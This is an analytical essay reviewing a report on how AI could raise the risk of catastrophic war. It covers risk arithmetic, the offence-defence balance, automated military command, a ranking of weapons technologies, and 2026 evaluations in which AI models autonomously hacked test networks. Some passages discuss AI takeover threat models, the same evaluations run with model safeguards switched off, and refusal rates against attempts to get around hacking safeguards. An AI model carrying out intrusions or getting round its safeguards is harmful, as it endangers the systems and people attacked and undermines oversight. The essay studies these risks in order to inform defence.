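The probability of the whole path is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened:

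P(path) = P(C) × P(B | C) × P(W | C, B) × P(E | C, B, W) × P(X | C, B, W, E)

The vertical bar means "given". Martin gives no numbers for the steps, but some invented figures show how the model works. Suppose the weapon already exists, so the first two probabilities are 100%. If there is a 10% chance of war, a 20% chance that the war escalates and a 5% chance that catastrophe follows, the overall risk is 0.1%.

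| Invented case | War starts | War escalates | Catastrophe follows | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Deadlier weapon | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Faster command systems | 15% | 30% | 5% | about 0.23% |
| Both | 15% | 30% | 25% | about 1.1% |

The deadlier weapon multiplies the overall risk by five without making war more likely. Martin's own example is raising the yield of nuclear weapons from megatons to gigatons, which might not increase tensions much but would make any nuclear war more dangerous. Faster command systems don't kill anyone directly, but they more than double the risk because they affect two steps. Together, the two changes add about twice as much risk as the sum of their separate effects. The 60 Second War combines them, which helps explain why Martin rates it the most severe story.

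If the deadlier weapon had only a 50% chance of existing, the risk would be 0.3%, halfway between 0.1% and 0.5%. A treaty that prevented its development would then reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

In reality, a change to one step may affect another. A more terrible weapon might frighten governments into avoiding war, which would offset some of the danger. A war might also start before anybody had built the weapon. Martin warns that a government could attack because it feared a rival would soon have an unbeatable lead in AI, or to seize the factories that make advanced chips. The five steps leave out such a war, as well as terrorism like the attack in Visigoths.

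### The background risk of an extinction-level war

A new weapon adds to an existing risk. Sammy Martin puts this background risk at around 1%, a figure taken from *How bad could a war get?* by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin (2022), but does not mention that the estimate covers the period up to 2100.

Clare extrapolated from past wars. Conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths have broken out about once every two years. Their death tolls may follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. A smaller α makes enormous wars more likely. According to *How bad could a war get?*, published estimates of α average 1.60, which would make a war twice as large as another about a third as likely.

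The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's version of the curve gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. About 39 wars would start between 2022 and 2100 at the historical rate, which makes the total risk about 1.2%. Clare's original estimate was just under 1%. The same method gives about 0.3% over twenty years, the outer limit of Martin's baseline.

Martin introduces the 1% when discussing the model's final step, but it already includes the chances that a war starts and grows, so it should be compared with the result of the whole multiplication. Using it as the probability of catastrophe given total war would count those chances twice.

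Clare and Rani Martin acknowledge weaknesses in the estimate. Only two of the studies they reviewed tested other curves, and in both, other curves also fitted the data. Very large wars are rare, many death tolls are uncertain, and small changes to the data can greatly alter the predicted chance of an extreme war. The method also treats wars from the nineteenth century onwards as if the same odds applied throughout.

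An even more serious problem is that an extinction-level war would be 30 to 100 times larger than the Second World War. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population. A power law with an exponent below 2 also has an infinite average, but no war can kill more people than there are. The power law must therefore stop holding at some death toll, which can't be determined from past wars.

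*Can a war cause human extinction?*, another analysis of historical war deaths, criticises the 1% estimate and favours a far lower one. One reply pointed out that the lower estimate implies a war that causes human extinction only once every 15 trillion years. It called this implausible given the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, continuing research on biological weapons and military interest in AI. The disagreement shows that the historical record can establish little about wars much larger than any it contains.

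The reply is right that the weapons matter more than the curve. But Clare and Rani Martin justify extending the curve to extinction partly by pointing to engineered diseases and military AI, so the 1% risk may not be a baseline that excludes AI. Adding a separate risk for AI-designed weapons could therefore count some of the same danger twice. The 1% estimate is a reason not to dismiss extinction-level war, but it is too uncertain to be a precise starting point for Martin's model.

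### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The Visigoths scenario depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders have to protect many targets, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Defences also take time to develop, test and install, so if AI lets thousands of small groups invent weapons quickly, some groups may attack before defences are ready.

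Martin gives several reasons to expect a better outcome. Governments and large companies have far more resources than terrorists, and strong economic reasons to invest in AI defences. They could use AI to detect preparations for an attack. Decentralised networks, emergency services and shelters could help society recover if an attack succeeded. Governments might also tightly control the most dangerous capabilities after the first warning signs. These responses would not have to stop every attack to prevent the permanent vulnerability in the story, though they might have to if a disease were deadly enough.

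The debate over the offense-defense balance is hard to settle in general terms. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there is no single balance to measure. Arguments conflict even within one field. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Tabarrok argued in a 2023 essay that the balance rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a response, finds the historical trend in conflict deaths less reassuring, but agrees that the subject still lacks a firm foundation after decades of scholarship.

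Martin returned to the question in July 2025 in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, written with a co-author who posts as Otto (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025). They ask whether obedient defensive AI could stop another AI powerful enough to take over the world. They focus on takeover, but the attacker may also be an AI that obeys an owner who wants to seize power. They judge that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyberspace, and that the balance in most other areas is unclear or depends on circumstances. They call these judgements speculative.

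One new argument is that defenders must obey the law, while attackers can hack computers, steal money and manipulate people. An AI working for a security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few rights to act elsewhere. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but other countries might treat that as an act of war. Defenders do have some advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities.

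Legal limits matter less against terrorists, because preparing a mass attack is already a crime and the police can intervene early. These limits still matter when the terrorists are abroad. In the Visigoths scenario, the cell operates in Syria, where an American police AI would have no authority and military action could widen a conflict.

The post also offers a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over, strong defences in all the other areas do not help. This is almost true by definition, but it corrects a common argument for layered defence, because extra layers help only if they protect the area under attack. As an invented example, suppose that three independent safeguards against a biological attack each fail 20% of the time. All three fail together only 0.8% of the time. But if an attack could be catastrophic in any of five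 separate areas, and the defences in each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 77%.

The 2025 post ends more gloomily than Martin's discussion of Visigoths. Otto and Martin still recommend several overlapping defences, but they warn that humanity could face an existential threat even if the technical problem of alignment were solved. They do not show that attackers would win. Their conclusion depends mostly on uncertain judgements about each area, and the theorem cannot be used to identify which area, if any, would be enough for a catastrophe.

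### Automated command and control

Military leaders receive information and give orders through command and control systems. Martin is unsure whether automating these systems would make war more or less likely.

Speed is the main danger. If one side's AI can plan and order an attack within minutes, the other side has less time to check a warning, call the enemy or reconsider. During the Cold War, human judgement kept several close calls from escalating, but the people involved had more time than an AI-driven conflict might allow. Leaders may also keep the formal right to decide while depending entirely on an AI system for information. That system might report an attack that is not happening, or an enemy might deliberately deceive it.

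AI could reduce the risk by giving leaders better information. A reliable AI adviser might detect that an apparent attack was an exercise, or suggest a response less likely to provoke the enemy. It could also prevent mistakes by tired or frightened people. Martin thinks the benefits are most likely if the system is hard to deceive and does not connect sensors to weapons without a human decision in between.

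Both effects can occur at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military has ten serious false alarms in a decade and its leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war over each one. The risk over the decade is about 1%. Suppose that AI then cuts the number of false alarms to one, but leaves so little time to check it that the chance of war rises to 1 in 50. The risk doubles to 2% despite the greater accuracy. With enough time to check, the same system would have reduced the risk to 0.1%, so the safety of automation depends on the time left for checking as well as on accuracy.

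Martin expects a country with a capable automated military command system to have a huge advantage over one without it, and doubts that either country could verify a ban. A government that fears its rival has automated command may therefore feel it must do the same, even if both would be safer with slower systems.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a commitment rules out letting an AI launch nuclear missiles by itself, but it does not limit the use of AI to detect attacks or advise leaders. Even if NATO and Russia made and kept the same commitment, the Catalytic Conflict scenario could still happen, because in it human leaders decide to act on a false alarm.

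## Which weapons technologies the report ranks as most dangerous

Martin sorts eight military technologies by how soon AI could make them more dangerous. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first. Martin bases this order on nine questions about each technology, and the questions follow the five steps from a new weapon to a catastrophe.

### The nine questions

In questions 1 to 3, Martin asks whether AI is forecast to gain the ability needed for weapons research soon, whether this will happen before AI transforms the whole economy, and whether AI could then do the research without scarce data or slow experiments. A weapon that needs generally capable AI is a less immediate threat, and Martin treats it as part of a wider acceleration of technology.

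Questions 4 to 6 concern obstacles to building the weapon: whether it needs advances in hardware, whether machines could take over its production, and whether treaties, the public or officials might stop it. Martin also considers how easily inspectors could check compliance with a ban. Nuclear materials are much easier to monitor than software.

Question 7 is whether defenders lack countermeasures, and question 8 is whether the weapon would start a war or escalate one. The weapon might do either by confusing governments about who attacked them, leaving them less time to decide, spreading to more groups or weakening deterrence. Question 9 is whether using the weapon could do more damage than a nuclear war.

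Martin answers on a five-point scale from "clearly yes" to "clearly no", but does not weight the answers or add them up. Adding them up would be unwise because the wording is inconsistent. On countermeasures, a "no" for cyberattacks means that defences exist, while a "no" for nuclear arms means that they don't. Martin also describes the 72 answers as separate research questions, none of which the report examines deeply.

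### The resulting order

| Time horizon | Technology | Main obstacle | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Biological weapons | Laboratory work and supplies | Deaths beyond those of a nuclear war |
| Within 5 years | Cyberattacks | Improving defences | Disrupted infrastructure, weaker nuclear deterrence |
| More than 5 years | Autonomous drones | Robotics and military procurement | Wars that are cheaper to start |
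| More than 5 years | Automated command and control | Institutional resistance | Rapid escalation |
| More than 5 years | Faster weapons research | Physical testing and production | Arms races and secret programmes |
| 10 to 30 years | Advanced nuclear arms | Complex, hazardous production | A more tempting first strike |
| 10 to 30 years | Nanoweapons | Major scientific advances | Damage that nobody can contain |
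| 10 to 30 years | Orbital weapons | Space hardware | Indiscriminate destruction worldwide |

The time horizons depend on when transformative AI arrives. Martin's intermediate period ends at that point, and the long-term weapons appear as such AI spreads through the economy. If progress is faster than Martin assumed, the three groups of weapons would appear closer together, although building the factories would still take time.

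A comparison of cyberattacks with advanced nuclear arms shows why software comes first:

| Question | Cyberattacks | Advanced nuclear arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can AI do the thinking soon? | Likely, since language models are good at programming | Probably not |
| 2. Before transformative AI? | Likely, except perhaps against well-defended opponents | Perhaps |
| 3. Can AI do the research? | Yes, almost all of it is software | No, though simulations may help |
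| 4. Possible without new hardware? | Yes | No |
| 5. Can machines do the production? | Not applicable | No, this might take humanoid robots |
| 6. Is opposition weak? | Norms are at an early stage | Treaties exist but are weakening |
| 7. Do defenders lack countermeasures? | No, and AI will improve them | Yes, without huge advances in missile defence |
| 8. Would it make war likelier? | Yes, attacks are easy to start and to deny | Yes, it could undermine deterrence |
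| 9. Worse than nuclear war? | No, unless the world is very heavily automated | Plausibly, if arsenals become more powerful overall |

Cyberattacks rank higher on the early questions, and nuclear arms rank higher on the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90% chance of greatly improving cyberattacks within five years and a 2% chance of doing the same for nuclear arms. For both to create the same risk in that period, the remaining steps to catastrophe would have to be 45 times as likely for nuclear arms as for cyberattacks. They might be, because Martin doubts that cyberattacks alone could do more damage than a nuclear war.

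The ranking is therefore mainly about urgency. Martin picks biological weapons and automated command and control, not cyberattacks, as the two technologies that seem most likely to contribute to a catastrophic war.

### Cyberattacks since the report

Martin expected AI to automate hacking soon, but thought that defeating a well-defended opponent might take more general abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

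AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which almost any criminal group could afford.

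The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows that AI can get through a fairly secure network on its own when nobody is actively defending it, but not that a member of the public could get the same help from the released model.

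The security company Irregular also found large gains when it tested models on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests showed a clearer upper limit, as neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 36.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June.

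Hacking involves two skills, and the evidence of a sudden advance is better for one than for the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well AI exploits known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The other skill is finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic began giving selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but notes that earlier models were already very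 good.

These results strongly support Martin's judgement that AI hacking would arrive early, but they don't change the answer to question 9. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Such attacks could do great harm without threatening humanity's survival. Martin thinks hacking could do more damage than a nuclear war only if the world were very heavily automated, or if attackers did something like break into automated military command systems.

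### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are harder to place in the near term, because Martin's early dates apply to existing weapons and the highest severity applies to new ones. Martin cites an Anthropic estimate that AI could speed up the development of biological weapons within two to three years, but notes that it covers only AI that reduces the expertise people need to make existing weapons. Martin describes the prospects for new, extremely destructive weapons as unknown.

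Visigoths gets its high severity score for a disease that would have to be a new weapon. AI help with existing weapons could still let people who lack the skill today carry out terrible attacks. An experiment showing that AI helped novices with laboratory work would support Martin's near-term date, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI could design something capable of causing extinction.

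Even if AI supplies the expertise, an attacker still needs specialised equipment, which about 30,000 people can use according to one estimate Martin quotes, and someone to do the physical work. AI's progress in hacking is a poor guide to how quickly it will overcome these obstacles, because a hacking attempt succeeds or fails almost at once and is easy to repeat, while experiments in biology take time and materials.

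Defences are also weak. An international treaty bans biological weapons, but Martin considers its enforcement poor and sees few practical steps towards better detection. AI might speed up work on cheap protective equipment, ultraviolet air disinfection and new vaccines, but Martin still thinks attackers have the advantage.

States have less reason than terrorists to use biological weapons, because a disease that spreads uncontrollably has little military value. Martin found no case of biological weapons escalating a war. He therefore puts them at the top of the list mostly because of the threat from small groups and the damage a single successful attack could do.

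### Drones and faster weapons research

Several countries were already producing simple autonomous weapons when Martin wrote the report. Martin names the Pentagon's Replicator programme as an early example. The intermediate ranking applies to more advanced drones, which could coordinate in swarms, handle unexpected situations without an operator and be produced in huge numbers. Drones in use today would contradict the ranking only if they combined these abilities.

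SammyDMartin ranks drones below software threats mainly because of hardware. The full report is less definite about this. Armies can adapt commercial drones with new software, so better control programs could make existing drones more dangerous before robotics improves much.

Martin is also unsure whether drones would make escalation more likely. They make attacks cheaper, which could tempt governments into wars they would otherwise avoid, but their precision might keep a conflict limited. Lasers and other defences against drones are under development. Martin thinks drones could do more damage than nuclear weapons only if used in enormous numbers.

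Faster weapons research is mainly a way of getting the other weapons sooner, including the long-term ones, so the eight technologies are not really independent of one another. Martin imagines AI cutting the time from concept to mass production of drone swarms from fifteen years to one. A government could then surprise its rivals, or run a secret programme with very few staff.

### What would change the order

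Martin lists ten developments that could change the ranking. Faster progress in robotics would have the widest effect. The ranking assumes that cost, regulation, slow procurement and technical problems will hold robots back. Without these constraints, drones and automated weapons research would become more urgent, and nuclear and orbital weapons might also arrive earlier. The rapid advance in hacking is not evidence that robotics is progressing faster, since it didn't require better machines.

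Stronger cyberdefence would move cyberattacks down the list. Martin reasons that a system may have only a limited number of weaknesses, so defenders who use AI to find and fix them all could make it almost impossible to attack. Something close to this may have happened with curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

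Most organisations are in a much worse position. In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Software makers were then issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The same was true in early November. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Alexander Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

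Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that none of them exploited new kinds of weakness. Finding flaws faster does not help an organisation that neglects basic security. So Sammy Martin's condition may hold for a few well-maintained programs, but nobody has met it for the institutions an attacker would want to disrupt.

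A shortage of biological data would delay AI-designed diseases until the long term. Martin assumes that data will not be a major obstacle, although the report's table lists it as a possible constraint. A shortage would have less effect on the nearer-term danger of AI helping people with existing weapons, because that depends on knowledge experts already have.

If research became easier to automate, the threat from biological, nuclear and nanotechnology weapons would be more urgent. This has partly happened in software, where METR found AI's research abilities improving rapidly in 2026. But Martin expected research that needs physical feedback to be the hard part to automate, and faster programming does not remove the need for laboratory tests.

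Martin also assumes that developers will stop people from tricking AI with hostile inputs before anyone uses it where failures could be disastrous. If they don't, automated weapons, command systems and cyberattacks all become more dangerous. Developers have not yet solved this problem. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the hacking safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 8.5% would still be alarming in a system that controlled weapons.

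### Recommendations

Martin addresses most of the recommendations to AI laboratories:

- Capabilities to avoid: training models specifically to persuade or manipulate, automating weapons development, and building tools for mass surveillance and control.
- Users whose access to the best models should be restricted: armed forces, AI companies that show signs of becoming dangerous monopolies, and authoritarian governments.
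- Rivals to worry about: authoritarian governments, large corporations, terrorists and other non-state groups, and individuals with cruel or destructive aims.

Martin derived these lists from the thirteen stories, and they do not match the weapons ranking well. Hacking is one of the two most urgent threats, but it is missing from the capabilities to avoid and appears only as something terrorists might do with AI.

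The leading laboratories have built models that are very good at hacking and then tried to control who can use this ability. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure important software. OpenAI makes its models refuse more hacking requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This differs from Martin's proposal to restrict whole classes of customer and has the advantage that defenders can still use the technology.

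Such controls work only on models that a company runs itself. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial AI. Martin advises laboratories not to release powerful models openly for this reason, but one company withholding its model achieves little if attackers can use a competitor's.

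The proposed limits on armed forces are the hardest to reconcile with the rest of Martin's work. Martin expects automated command and control to give a huge advantage, so if a laboratory refused to supply it, a government would have strong reasons to get it elsewhere. Under the Strategic Advantage plan, the government would control the laboratories anyway.

A broad restriction could also hurt defence, since the NCSC, which helped design the tests that revealed Astra's abilities, is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Martin's narrower warning, against heavily automating anything "directly related to decision-making", is easier to justify. A laboratory that followed it could help a military protect its networks but refuse to build a system that decides when to attack.
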